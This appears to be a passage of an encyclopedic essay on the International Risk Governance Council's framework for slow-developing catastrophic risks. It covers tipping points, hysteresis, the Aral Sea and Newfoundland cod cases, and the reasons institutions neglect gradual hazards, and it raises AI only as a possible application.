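# The International Risk Governance Council's framework for slow-developing catastrophic risks, and its fit to AI

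## The council, its reports and the systems thinking behind them

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) was a Swiss non-profit foundation that studied, from 2003 to 2023, how societies deal with risks that no single authority controls. Part of its work concerned what it called slow-developing catastrophic risks, which hardly anyone notices at first but which may end in an abrupt change of a whole system, with great loss of life or wealth. A typical case is the Aral Sea in Central Asia, which shrank for decades while irrigation projects drew off the rivers that fed it. IRGC developed the idea for ecosystems and for the technical systems people depend on. Some harms that people now attribute to artificial intelligence (AI), such as worker displacement and the erosion of human agency, would also build up gradually, which raises the question of how far the framework applies to them.

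### From Geneva to Lausanne

IRGC grew out of informal talks among company heads, officials and academics at the Engelberg Forum in Switzerland, as Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025) recount in *The International Risk Governance Council*, a history by people who helped run the council. The Swiss government helped create the foundation, which opened in Geneva in 2003. José Mariano Gago, Portugal's science minister, chaired the first board, and Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University chaired the scientific council that drew up the work programme. Early funding came from the Swiss state and from companies that carried large risks, among them the reinsurer Swiss Re and the French electricity company EDF.

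The founders used the word "governance" because they had concluded that nobody could simply manage or control many of the risks that worried them. Managing a risk requires someone with authority over its source and a settled idea of what to protect, as a factory owner has when putting a guard on a machine. Nobody has both for carbon dioxide emissions, which *White Paper on Risk Governance*, by the sociologist Ortwin Renn, gives as an example of a risk that starts in many countries at once and has global effects. The paper also covers risks that cross a border, such as air pollution, and risks that every country faces at home.

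IRGC (2008) held that neither government nor industry can deal with such problems alone. Each handles what it is directly responsible for, and both have to take part in a wider process when a problem needs everyone. Risk governance in this sense covers all the people, rules and procedures through which a society gathers and shares information about a risk and decides what to do.

There is also a political reason for the word. Marie-Valentine Florin, IRGC's managing director, and Jianhua Xu of Peking University defined risk as an uncertain negative consequence for something that humans value. An engineer can estimate probability and damage, but somebody also has to establish what people value, and people may disagree. Florin and Xu (2014), in *Risk Governance*, therefore distinguished a lack of data, which calls for caution and for systems that can withstand surprises, from a conflict of values,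 which calls for discussion. Their example of a value conflict is the displacement of a population whose land has become uninhabitable. They thought governance most useful where some people create a risk and others bear it.

After almost a decade, the Swiss state secretariat for education and research reviewed IRGC and proposed that an academic institution take it in. The staff moved in June 2012 to EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, which then paid most of IRGC's costs. EPFL had offered to create an International Risk Governance Center, with the same initials, and IRGC says the Center ran its activities from 2015. According to EPFL, the Center stopped work on 31 July 2023, and the foundation closed soon afterwards. IRGC said the Center closed because its managing director retired. Morgan and colleagues describe a long-running difficulty in finding other funders for a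 university centre that acted as a think tank for an international public. They write that its leaders explored mergers with several Swiss bodies before giving up. The remaining assets went to the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss federal research institute. A newer network called ASRA is developing its own framework, which elaborates on IRGC's work.

### From the Venice workshop to the 2018 guidelines

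The work on slow-developing catastrophic risks began in Venice in August 2011, when IRGC and a local academy, the Istituto Veneto, brought together a small group of scientists and policymakers for three days. They discussed dangers that develop so slowly that they stay practically invisible, with their main effects appearing only in the long term. At this stage, IRGC used "catastrophe" to mean any sudden shift of a system from one state to another, whether good or bad.

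Len Fisher, a physicist at the University of Bristol, attended and wrote up the results. He came to the subject through the ecologist Marten Scheffer, whose research on predicting sudden shifts was, Fisher (2018) recalls in *Global challenges*, a major stimulus for his 2011 book on early-warning signs. His concept note for IRGC, "Preparing for Future Catastrophes", appeared in 2013. IRGC's project page, *Governance principles for slow-developing risks that may have potentially catastrophic consequences*, summarises the note's central claim that catastrophes are inevitable because the potential for them lies in the make-up of complex societies, economies and ecosystems. Fisher also asked whether anyone can predict them early enough to act. He concluded that the best protection, and often the only one, is a society that can respond and adapt quickly, and he outlined an approach for governments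 that would cut across their administrative boundaries.

That left open how much science could contribute, and IRGC took up the question at a second workshop on 27 and 28 June 2013, at Swiss Re's conference centre in Zurich. Participants discussed how to base policy on evidence when scientists respond with a further question or have no evidence either way, and how little scientists and policymakers know about each other's constraints and incentives. In announcing the meeting, IRGC cautioned that the timing and impact of a sudden shift are both hard to predict because complexity and random variation blur causes and consequences.

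In *Governance of Slow-developing Catastrophic Risks* (2015), a review for IRGC, Anjali Nursimulu combined material from the two workshops with scientific literature and real cases. She divided the subject into evaluation, management and governance, and argued that these risks are difficult for policymakers because they are not imminent and nobody can be sure what will follow if a shift does occur.

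The last step was IRGC's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018), to which more than 40 experts contributed through two workshops in 2017. The guidelines dealt with systemic risk, the risk that a whole system breaks down and not just one of its parts, and no longer treated slow-developing catastrophic risk as a separate subject. Slow, imperceptible change became one of the ways a system can break down, alongside sudden shocks from outside. Fisher had addressed governments, whereas the guidelines offer companies and public bodies a seven-step procedure for navigating a change in their surroundings. A single organisation can follow this procedure on its own, but doing so cannot slow the build-up of a risk to which thousands of others contribute.

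This work was a small part of IRGC's output. Morgan and colleagues list more than forty publications for 2012 to 2023 and place only one, Nursimulu's review, under the heading of slow-developing catastrophic risks.

### The limits IRGC set itself

IRGC dealt with risks to health, safety, the environment and security, but not with primarily economic or social risks, as Morgan and colleagues state in the first endnote of their history. The 2018 guidelines more narrowly exclude purely financial risks, and cover only systems that link people with technology or nature.

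In practice, IRGC applied this limit loosely. The first example in its guidelines is the financial crisis of 2008. Another is personal transport, where automated driving and ride services such as Uber threaten taxi companies, many of which did not see the change coming and lost a large share of their business. IRGC adds that transitions create losers as well as winners, and that the losers need support to recover and adapt. This is an economic and social risk. Still, IRGC never set out to explain unemployment or the distribution of power, so anyone who applies its ideas to the effects of AI on work or human agency is extending them beyond their original remit.

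### Feedback, tipping points and the ball in the cup

All of these reports draw on the idea of a complex adaptive system, which has many parts that react to one another and to their surroundings, so that the whole behaves in ways the parts alone do not explain. Ecosystems, cities and economies are examples. Feedback holds such a system steady or drives it away from its earlier state. Damping, or "negative", feedback works against a change. When fishing thins out a stock, the remaining fish have more food each, more of their young survive, and the stock recovers. Amplifying, or "positive", feedback pushes a change further in the same direction, whether or not the change is desirable. For example, savers who see others emptying their accounts hurry to empty their own, which weakens the bank and alarms more savers.

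IRGC used an image from Scheffer's book *Critical Transitions in Nature and Society* to explain how the two kinds of feedback interact. A ball rests in one of two hollows separated by a ridge, and its position represents the system's present state. Damping feedback prevails inside a hollow, so a nudged ball rolls back to the bottom. If the ball crosses the ridge, it rolls into the other hollow and comes to rest there. The system thus has two self-sustaining stable states.

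A hard enough knock will send the ball over the ridge even if the landscape doesn't change. But slowly growing pressure can also make the hollow shallower until it disappears, and then the ball rolls away without a knock. The level of pressure at which this starts is the tipping point, and the move to the other hollow is a critical transition, or regime shift. Usually both causes are at work, because the shallower the hollow, the smaller the knock needed. Investigators who look only at the final knock will therefore miss the years in which the hollow was becoming shallower. Fisher gives the example of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy in September 2008 set off a global collapse, although earlier bank failures had sometimes done only local damage.

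A textbook equation does the same work as the picture and makes it possible to put numbers to it. Let *x* be the state of the system and *p* the pressure on it, in arbitrary units, and let the state change over time at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *p* + *x* − *x*³.

The term *x* amplifies any departure from zero, and the term −*x*³ damps large ones. When *p* is between about −0.385 and 0.385 (exactly, ±2/(3√3)), the system has two stable resting states, with an unstable point between them that corresponds to the ridge. Suppose the system starts in the lower state, and the pressure rises very slowly past the upper limit and then falls just as slowly.

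| Pressure *p* | Resting state as pressure rises | Resting state as pressure falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.63 |
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |

The middle column, read upwards from zero, illustrates a slow-developing catastrophic risk. Increasing the pressure from 0 to 0.38 moves the state by only 0.37, but increasing it by another 0.01 moves the state by 1.79. Someone who had watched the system carefully up to 0.38 and extended the trend would have expected that last increase to change almost nothing.

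The right-hand column shows why relieving the pressure may not bring back the old state. At *p* = 0 the pressure is back to its starting level, but the system rests at 1.00 instead of −1.00. The old hollow has reappeared, but the ball is now in the other one, and damping feedback keeps it there. The ball returns only if the pressure falls far below its original level, past −0.385. Scientists call this dependence on the path hysteresis. In practice, it means that repair can be much harder than prevention.

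IRGC offers the Aral Sea as a real example. The lake began to shrink in the 1960s, had lost nine-tenths of its size by 2007, and its eastern basin was completely dry in 2014. IRGC concludes that the ecosystem could not return to its original state even after the cause had gone, because it had crossed a threshold. The case does not demonstrate this effect, known as hysteresis, because IRGC reports no attempt to return the rivers to the lake and see whether it recovered. The lake may have stayed small simply because its water still goes to cotton and wheat fields. The case does illustrate how damage spreads from one system to another. The exposed lake bed became a desert of salt and pesticide residue, and the wind carried the poisoned dust to people across the region.

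Fisher also uses the physicist Per Bak's image of a sandpile, in which someone adds grains one at a time until one sets off a slide. Unlike the ball and cup, it shows that the slide may be a trickle or may take down the whole pile, and that nobody can tell beforehand which it will be. But the sandpile has no second stable state and builds up towards the same slope after a slide, so it cannot explain why a collapse should be hard to reverse. Fisher came to think that the image does not describe what goes on inside a system, and turned to networks, in which a small disturbance travels along the connections between the parts. He has kept to that approach since, for instance in Fisher and Sandberg (2022), *A safe governance space for humanity*, on the governance of global catastrophic risks.

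IRGC and Fisher, its main author on the subject, do not quite agree on how general critical transitions are. Fisher writes that every complex adaptive network has within it the possibility of a sudden shift to a new state. IRGC is more guarded. It says that such systems "often" have alternative stable states, and in its announcement of the Zurich workshop it made the existence of such shifts depend on the system's non-linearities. The equation supports IRGC's version. Changing the amplifying term *x* to −*x* leaves only one resting state for each level of pressure. The state then follows the pressure smoothly, with no jump, and comes all the way back when the pressure eases. A harm can therefore grow slowly and become very large without any tipping point. Fisher's claim that these catastrophes are inevitable depends on the general statement, which is less well supported than IRGC's. For any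 particular system, such as a fishery or a labour market, someone has to show which feedback would amplify the change and what second state would then sustain itself.

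## What counts as a slow-developing catastrophic risk

A risk must meet three conditions to fit IRGC's definition. In the wording Nursimulu used in 2015, its development is "hardly discernible at first or by non-experts", it may lead to a critical transition, and that transition can cause catastrophic loss of life or economic losses.

The words "as a result" mean that the losses must come from the transition, so a slow hazard that kills many people in some other way does not qualify. Other parts of the wording are loose. Because of the "or", a risk that specialists can see still counts if the public cannot see it, which is true of many technical hazards. And since the transition only has to be possible, ruling a risk out would require showing that a system has no tipping point, which hardly anyone can do for an economy or an ocean.

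A policy proposal quoted in Polycrisis Transition's *Risk Science*, apparently IRGC's concept note of 2013, gives four further features of these risks. They are systemic, and they unfold over long periods with much uncertainty. They are "manufactured", in the political sense that somebody is to blame for them or should have predicted them. Many also cross borders, which leaves it unclear who is responsible for dealing with them. The proposal presents these features as reasons the risks are hard to handle, and they work better as typical features than as extra conditions. Human origin cannot be a requirement, because IRGC accepts that regime shifts also happen in nature without human influence. Calling a risk "manufactured" is also hard to reconcile with calling it almost invisible, since blaming people for failing to predict something assumes they could have seen it coming.

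### Conventional, emerging and systemic risks

IRGC calls a risk conventional if it is well known and has rules that have proved to work, as with car accidents, salmonella or bicycle theft. An insurer can estimate next year's car accidents from last year's. That method fails for a system near a tipping point, because the records all come from a state that the system is about to leave.

An emerging risk is new, or familiar but in unfamiliar conditions, such as malaria spreading to higher latitudes. The term describes how well people understand a risk, not its speed or size. Some emerging risks turn out to be minor, as IRGC acknowledged in a concept note, *Emerging risks* (2010). The note mentioned the rise of obesity in developed countries, the H1N1 flu epidemic and the financial crisis as problems that a single account of emerging risks could cover. By 2018 IRGC was listing obesity as a conventional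 risk. Risk managers had become familiar with it, but that doesn't mean it had become less harmful. A slow-developing catastrophic risk can likewise stop being an emerging risk once everybody knows about it, long before the danger has passed.

Also in 2010, IRGC's *The Emergence of Risks* listed twelve factors that help risks to emerge: scientific unknowns, loss of safety margins, positive feedback, differences in susceptibility, conflicts over interests and values, social change, technological advance, "temporal complications", poor communication, unequal access to information, perverse incentives and malice. Two of them, positive feedback and loss of safety margins, correspond to the mechanics of a critical transition. A system loses its margins as its parts become more closely connected, work faster and come under more stress, much as the hollow under the ball becomes shallower. Temporal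 complications do not require a tipping point. They include harm that becomes evident only after a long time, or that unfolds on a timescale that does not match the horizons of analysts and policymakers.

IRGC borrowed a model of causation in which several combinations of factors can each produce the same result, so it did not expect all twelve factors to be present at once. In its illustration, factors A, B and E together are enough, as are C, E and J. The illustration includes other combinations too, and no factor appears in all of them. The list therefore helps someone look for a risk's origins, but it cannot show whether the risk is a slow-developing catastrophic one.

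The most closely related concept is systemic risk, which refers to how far a failure spreads, while "slow-developing" refers to how it builds up. Every slow-developing catastrophic risk is also systemic, because a critical transition changes a whole system. But many systemic risks are not slow. IRGC's list of systemic risks includes pandemics and cyber-security failures, both of which can spread within weeks.

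### Sudden shocks and slow pressure

Some disasters have no build-up in the society they strike. The clearest case is an asteroid impact, which Fisher and Sandberg list among the external threats to humanity. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, separates acute triggers from chronic ones in *Resilience Strategies and Approaches to Contain Systemic Threats*. An acute trigger is a rare, violent event that is hard to predict and pushes a fairly stable system into a different state. A chronic trigger, such as slight overfishing or a gradual shift in climate, has little effect at first but can become unstoppable. The OECD contrasts a local oil spill, which is unlikely to change most of the Pacific permanently, with constant microplastic pollution, which could. The OECD chapter draws heavily on IRGC's 2018 guidelines, so its agreement with IRGC is not independent support.

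Many real disasters have both kinds of trigger. In South-East Asia, shrimp farmers cleared mangrove forests that had sheltered the coast from storms and waves. IRGC reports that the 2004 tsunami did less damage in places that had kept their mangroves. *The Causal Mechanisms of Global Polycrisis* (2023), a study of how world crises become entangled, argues that a global crisis arises when fast trigger events combine with slow stresses to push a system out of its equilibrium.

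Even so, slow damage before a sudden disaster is not enough to meet IRGC's definition. Clearing the mangroves made the coast more vulnerable because it removed a barrier to waves, but this effect does not depend on a tipping point.

### The Aral Sea

The Aral Sea case comes closest to meeting the full definition and is well documented. The lake has no outlet and loses its water by evaporation. In an average year between 1911 and 1960, its two rivers brought in 56 cubic kilometres of water and rain added 9, while 66 evaporated. The lake's average yearly level varied by less than a metre during the first six decades of the twentieth century (Micklin, Aladin and colleagues, 2020, *The Aral Sea*).

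Farmers had irrigated the region for at least 3,000 years without emptying the lake, partly because much of the water drained from the fields back into the rivers. As people took more from the rivers, the deltas also flooded less, so less water was lost there to evaporation and to plants that use a lot of it. These effects offset much of what the farmers took. But the irrigated area grew from about 5 million hectares in 1960 to 8.2 million by 2010, and the effects no longer offset enough of the water taken.

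| Year | Area (km²) | Volume (km³) | Salinity (grams per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67,499 | 1,089 | 10 |
| 1971 | 60,200 | 925 | 12 |
| 1976 | 55,700 | 763 | 14 |
| 1989 | 39,734 | 364 | 30 |
| 2009 | 7,146 | 83 | 8 in the north, over 100 in the main southern basins |
| 2014 | 6,990 | 82 | 8 in the north, over 150 in the western basin |

In the first decade, the lake lost only 11 per cent of its area, and its salinity rose by only about 1.5 grams per litre. The fish still suffered early, because the shallows where they spawned became salty faster than the open water. Adult fish grew more slowly from 1971, the native species had stopped reproducing by the mid-1970s, and the fishery had collapsed by 1981. Tens of thousands of people lost their jobs.

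The small animals that the fish ate disappeared in bursts. Most freshwater species vanished between 1971 and 1976, when salinity passed 12 to 13 grams per litre. The remaining community then stayed fairly stable until about 1985, even as the water kept getting saltier. A second wave of losses began when salinity reached 27 grams per litre in 1987. The steady rise in salinity caused sudden losses separated by a stable period, as one would expect in a system with thresholds.

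The Aral Sea is a weaker example of a hard-to-see risk than IRGC's use of it suggests. Micklin and colleagues write that fishery experts realised in the 1950s, before the lake began to shrink, that the irrigation plans would make it saltier and ruin the fishery. Biologists brought in salt-tolerant species in preparation. By 1971 the lake's level had dropped by more than two metres, which was easy to measure. The Aral Sea meets the visibility condition only because the definition covers risks that non-experts cannot see.

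The critical transition is harder to judge. IRGC called the shift irreversible, but much of the northern ecosystem has since recovered as the pressure eased. The lake split in two between 1987 and 1989, and in 1992 local authorities built an earthen dike to keep water in the smaller northern part. A storm destroyed it in 1999 and killed two people. A proper dike and dam followed in 2005, costing about 86 million dollars including work along the river. Salinity fell below its level of the early 1960s, native fish came back from the rivers, and the catch rose from 695 tonnes in 2005 to 6,000 tonnes in 2016. Plotnikov, Aladin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Past, Present and Future of the Aral Sea* that the deltas and nearby lakes had served as refuges for many species. The Aral trout and the Aral sturgeon, however, are extinct.

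The southern part of the Aral Sea has not recovered because too little water reaches it. Micklin and colleagues calculate that if the rivers again delivered 56 cubic kilometres a year, the whole lake would reach about nine-tenths of its eventual area in 45 years. Between 1992 and 2011 they delivered 8.8 cubic kilometres a year. The lake's size has no second stable state, because it shrinks until evaporation matches the inflow and grows again when the inflow rises.

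Farming keeps the southern Aral Sea dry. Irrigation accounts for 92 per cent of the water taken from the basin, and the economies of the surrounding countries depend on it so heavily that Micklin and colleagues think a large cut is improbable. Once farms and jobs depend on the diverted water, it becomes harder to give back. So if the system includes the farms and countries as well as the lake, it has moved into a self-sustaining state. Including them is fair because IRGC wrote about systems that link people with nature. The Aral Sea then meets all three conditions, though the ones on visibility and the transition have to be read generously.

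### Asbestos and sea-level rise

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral long used for insulation, causes cancer and other lung disease, often decades after a worker has breathed in the dust. The harm is hard to see at first, and asbestos has killed a great many people. It fits IRGC's factor of temporal complications well, but it does not meet IRGC's definition of a slow-developing catastrophic risk because it involves no critical transition. Each exposed worker adds to the later toll, and there is no level of use at which the toll suddenly jumps to a new level and stays there. Deaths continue long after a country bans the material because of the delay between exposure and illness, but they decline as the exposed generation dies out, so they are not evidence of an irreversible regime shift.

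Sea-level rise is too visible to qualify. Tide gauges and satellites measure it, governments plan for it, and IRGC itself stated in 2010, as a matter of course, that the sea would slowly rise. The definition is best read as requiring that the people who would have to act on a risk do not notice it growing. On the loosest reading, sea-level rise would still qualify, because people on the shore do not notice a few millimetres a year. But so would almost any gradual environmental change, however closely scientists were watching it. Scientists know much less about whether a large ice sheet is close to a tipping point, so that narrower danger fits the definition better than sea-level rise as a whole.

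### Slow causes and slow harms

Asbestos and the drying of the Aral Sea are slow-developing risks in different ways. "Slow" can describe the cause, as when pressure builds over years and ends in a sudden collapse, or the harm itself, as when damage accumulates steadily without a sudden collapse.

If a hazard kills *r* people every year, the total after *t* years is *r* × *t*, so 1,000 deaths a year make 10,000 after ten years and 50,000 after fifty. Past deaths are a reliable guide to future ones, and halving the hazard halves the deaths that follow, whether the reduction comes early or late. With a slow cause, as in the ball-and-cup equation, the damage so far is a poor guide to what is coming, and reducing the cause after the tipping point may achieve almost nothing.

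IRGC's mathematics and advice deal with slow causes. When it announced the Zurich workshop, IRGC described slow-developing catastrophic risks as specific to systems with several interacting feedback loops, and asked how policy could deal with slow risks that can cause sudden shifts or collapse. Its 2018 guidelines give people inside a system two aims, to prevent a shift to a worse state or to help bring about a shift to a better one. These aims would be of little use to an official responsible for asbestos. The useful measures for asbestos are exposure limits, medical records and substitute materials, which are all part of ordinary regulation.

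Some of IRGC's language can nevertheless be read the other way. Its account of the Venice workshop describes risks whose main impacts become apparent only in the long term, which is as true of asbestos as of a collapsing lake. Fisher's later work with Sandberg has a similar problem. They argue that the main threats to humanity all behave as complex adaptive networks, and they match each threat with the features of such networks. They list tipping points as the way small changes have large effects in climate change, but leave that entry blank for rising inequality and political polarisation. Both may do great harm, but the comparison gives no reason to expect a sudden break in either.

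A single case can involve both a slow harm and a slow cause. Fishing on the Aral Sea declined steadily for years before it ended. A slow harm can also become a slow cause if it erodes something that keeps a system stable, but this requires a mechanism that someone has to identify.

### How large a loss is catastrophic

IRGC's definition mentions deaths and economic losses but gives no figure for either. Fisher and Sandberg, however, count a global risk as serious if it is likely to harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of dollars, a criterion they credit to Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

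The tens of thousands of jobs lost around the Aral Sea fall far short of that standard. Dust storms and illness affect many more people, though hardly the whole world, and Fisher and Sandberg were writing about global risks. IRGC evidently used a lower threshold, since the lake was one of its leading examples. Fisher and Sandberg's measure is also broader than IRGC's in one respect, because it counts people who are badly affected without dying or losing money. It would count a population's loss of political freedom, while IRGC's wording would count that loss only if deaths or economic losses followed.

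Neither standard sets a period over which to add up losses. This matters a great deal for slow harms, though hardly at all for sudden collapses. A loss of 50 billion dollars a year reaches two trillion after forty years, so almost any persistent harm, including car accidents, would count as a catastrophe over a long enough period. IRGC excludes such cases by requiring a critical transition. A definition that drops this requirement to include slow harms would need a time limit instead.

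Choosing the figure is partly a matter of values. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, does not define catastrophic risk, according to Modern Diplomacy's *IPCC’s Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk* (2024). The panel says that deciding which risks are "severe" is partly a value judgement, which can differ between communities and countries. The article objects that without criteria, people use such words inconsistently, which makes them less useful to policymakers.

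A numerical threshold would make the usage consistent, but the people who choose it may not be the ones who bear the loss. The proposal behind the four features includes identifying who would suffer and who would benefit if a transition occurred. Around the Aral Sea, this was fairly clear. Farmers got water for cotton and wheat, and fishing towns lost their livelihood. The irrigation plans went ahead even though fishery experts expected that loss, so the planners must have thought it was acceptable, or at least acceptable for others to bear.

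## Why institutions neglect gradual hazards

IRGC thinks people tend to underestimate risks like the one to the Aral Sea. Its reasons are scattered over several publications. Some are about mistakes in reasoning, while others would hold even if everyone reasoned perfectly.

### IRGC's explanation

IRGC (2018) gave four reasons, drawn mainly from Renn's work. It applied them to systemic risks in general, whether slow or fast.

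Institutions neglect gradual hazards partly because people intuitively expect a cause to lie close to its effect in time and space, so they look for the source of a problem near the damage. In a complex system, a small change may take decades to cause harm, and then do so somewhere else. For example, a cotton grower upstream on one of the Aral Sea's rivers never saw the dust storms that irrigation helped cause hundreds of kilometres away.

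Institutions also neglect gradual hazards because each is responsible for only part of the system, and none has the legitimacy to act on the whole. For example, one ministry runs a lake's canals and another its fishing fleet, and each can do its own job well while the lake shrinks.

People also learn by trial and error. This fails in a system with a tipping point because the results stay good until the system reaches that point, as in the ball-and-cup equation. IRGC adds that by then the damage may be so great that learning from it is impossible or not worth the harm.

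The last of the four is free-riding, in which each party leaves prevention to the others. Suppose 1,000 boats share a fish stock, and one crew leaves 10,000 dollars' worth of fish in the sea, where they breed and add 30,000 dollars to future catches. The fleet gains overall, but the crew that held back gets only a thousandth of the added catch, or 30 dollars. Each crew does better by continuing to fish, even though all of them would be better off if they all held back. Better information might correct a faulty intuition or a misleading run of good results, but it would not stop free-riding, because the crews are not making a mistake. IRGC recommends designing incentives that work without requiring people to change their nature.

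IRGC's earlier work on slow-developing catastrophic risks adds three more reasons for neglect. First, the horizon is long, so today's officials bear the burden of prevention while their successors get the credit. Second, as Nursimulu stressed, the harm is not imminent. Something else is always more urgent, and each year, putting off a slow problem for another year seems harmless. Third, "manufactured" risks, as the proposal quoted in Polycrisis Transition calls them, bring blame. This probably discourages action because acknowledging a man-made risk raises the question of who let it grow, and the people best placed to acknowledge it are often those responsible.

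Blame can also make officials too quick to act. According to IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009), critics often accuse public administrators of excessive caution, partly because under-reacting draws more criticism than over-reacting. Blame can encourage both neglect and overreaction if timing matters. An official has reason to fear a disaster that may strike next year, while still in office, but much less reason to fear one that will appear after retirement. Blame therefore encourages neglect mainly when the hazard is far off, and it is doubtful that blame is a separate reason for neglect.

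### Missed warnings and ignored warnings

The 2009 report lists 23 common failures, which it calls risk governance deficits. Ten occur when people assess a risk and thirteen when they manage it. This division matters because better monitoring would help institutions that did not know about a danger, but not those that knew and did too little.

People can miss a warning because the signal is faint. If a new technology makes a common disease slightly more common, doctors may not notice the extra cases, and even epidemiologists may struggle to find them in the statistics. People can also miss a warning when the system itself changes, because past experience becomes a poor guide. IRGC's clearest example is AIDS, which doctors first diagnosed in Los Angeles in 1981. Researchers reviewing the medical literature estimated that some Americans had the virus in the 1960s or earlier. Infected people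 showed no noticeable symptoms for years, so the virus spread widely before anyone could identify it.

In other cases someone receives the warning but no one acts on it, for which IRGC gives several reasons. The information may never reach the people who decide. Early evidence is inconclusive almost by definition, so some experts will dispute it. There may also be an "unwillingness to know" when the news would upset someone's plans or interests.

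Institutions can be slow to act even on a hazard they know about, as Britain was with asbestos. Accounts of the health hazard date from 1898. The government introduced dust controls in 1931 but enforced them only in part. It set exposure limits in 1984 and banned the material in 1999. IRGC attributes the delay to concern for profits, jobs and tax revenue, which were immediate, while the cancers took 10 to 50 years to appear.

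Britain handled BSE, or "mad cow disease", more quickly but with a similar fault. In May 1988, two years after the first diagnosis in cattle, a meeting at a national standards institute concluded that the disease might pass to humans, but officials kept assuring the public that beef was safe. By September 2009, 165 people in Britain had died of the human form. The agriculture ministry was responsible for both food safety and promoting the farming industry. It cooperated poorly with the health department, which fits IRGC's point about divided responsibility. But the conflict between safety and trade lay within the agriculture ministry, so giving that ministry authority over the whole problem would not have removed it.

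IRGC's categories do not always match what happened. It uses the American mortgage crisis of 2007 as an example of missed warnings, but it also reports that Edward Gramlich, a governor of the US central bank, warned the bank's chairman, Alan Greenspan, about abusive lending as early as 2000. Greenspan received that warning, and warnings about asbestos and most of the fisheries in the 2009 report were received too. In these cases some people saw the danger for years, and the difficulty was getting anyone to act on it. This fits poorly with IRGC's definition of slow-developing catastrophic risks, which stresses how hard they are to see.

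### Newfoundland cod

The cod fishery off Newfoundland, Canada, involved both kinds of failure, one after the other. Catches of northern cod peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when many foreign trawlers were fishing the Grand Banks, and had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes by 1978. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles, and its federal government began setting a yearly quota for nearly all of the stock, using scientists' estimates of how many fish there were. By the late 1980s catches were back to around 250,000 tonnes, and the recovery seemed to be going well.

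IRGC reports that later reassessments found scientists had overestimated the cod stock by as much as 100 per cent. With an error that large, a quota meant to take a fifth of the stock would take two-fifths. Part of the error came from using trawlers' catch rates to measure abundance. The remaining cod gathered in dense shoals that well-equipped offshore crews could still find, so the trawlers' catches per hour stayed high as the stock shrank. Inshore fishers, who had to wait for the cod to come to the coast, were catching less. Some of them raised the alarm, as did some scientists.

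According to IRGC, the government's scientists also became confident about two years before the collapse that the estimates were much too high. They had advised a catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the government allowed 235,000. IRGC says that managers preferred to listen to the offshore fleet, whose representatives were still optimistic. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put some 30,000 people out of work. It expected the closure to last two years, but Canada did not reopen the commercial fishery until June 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, little more than 2 per cent of the 1968 catch.

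IRGC's claim about trial and error fits this case best. The offshore fleet fished hard every year and kept getting good catches, which seemed to confirm each season that cod were plentiful. The claim about intuition fits less closely. Offshore trawling reduced the number of fish that later reached the coast, but people could also blame the poor inshore catches on a much nearer cause, the cold water close to shore.

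Free-riding explains the overfishing of the 1960s better than that of the 1980s. Before 1977 any country's ships could fish most of the banks, so a crew that held back left more for its rivals. After that a quota limited the total catch, so free-riding by individual boats could no longer explain why the total was too high. But companies and communities could still press for a larger quota, knowing that others would share the later loss.

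The claim about spread responsibility fails because Canada's fisheries minister had the legal power to cut the quota for almost the whole stock, and scientists had recommended a figure. The time horizon was also short by then, since the collapse was only a few years away. The government held back because lower quotas would certainly eliminate jobs at once, while the collapse was still a forecast. IRGC writes that policymakers wanted above all to avoid the politically disastrous decision to halt or sharply reduce fishing. In that situation an official gets blamed for acting, because the people who lose their jobs know who made the decision.

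Several scientists have defended the people involved, concluding that nobody could have foreseen the collapse earlier given the data, the knowledge of the time and the managers' dependence on a single number from the scientists. This is a fair defence of the quotas set while the estimates were still high, but not of a quota set at twice the level the scientists advised.

This also happened outside Canada. In 1985 scientists recommended that no one fish for capelin, a small prey fish, in the Barents Sea in 1986. The joint Norwegian-Soviet commission set a quota anyway for political reasons, and crews could not find enough fish to fill it.

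The North Sea herring fishery shows that institutions can break this pattern. In the 1960s, up to 80 per cent of the catch consisted of young fish, a clear sign of trouble. Regulators did too little, and the stock collapsed in 1975–76. When similar signs appeared in 1995, the authorities acted fast, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without even a temporary closure. IRGC credits support from the industry, which remembered the earlier collapse and consisted of a few companies with enough capital to plan ahead. The small number of companies supports the claim about free-riding, because a small group can more easily reach and keep an agreement, and each member gets a larger share of the benefit. But the case counts against IRGC's later statement that a collapse is too destructive to learn from. The industry and its regulators learned from the first collapse, and were able to because the herring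 came back.

### What voters reward

IRGC's points about long horizons assume that politicians gain little from preventing distant harm. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested a version of this assumption in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They used American county data on disaster damage, federal disaster spending and votes in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 to examine whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more. They distinguished spending on relief after a disaster from spending on preparation beforehand.

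Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. During the period they studied, the federal government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and roughly $200 million a year on preparedness.

This is good evidence that the incentive exists, since it comes from real elections rather than surveys. It doesn't show that politicians spent so little on preparation because they had noticed how people voted. It is also about floods and storms, which are sudden. After a flood, a president can win gratitude by helping people in a particular place at a particular time, while a slow hazard may never offer such a moment. If voters do not reward protection against a kind of disaster they have already seen, they are unlikely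 to reward protection against one that has not yet happened, though this is an inference that Healy and Malhotra did not test. Some slow hazards, unlike floods, are also the subject of organised campaigns, which can make doing nothing politically damaging.

### Creeping normality and "unsexy" risks

The geographer Jared Diamond offered another explanation in *Collapse* (2005), which he called "creeping normalcy". When conditions worsen slowly, with many ups and downs, people gradually lower their idea of what is normal. No single year is much worse than the one before, so action doesn't seem necessary in any given year.

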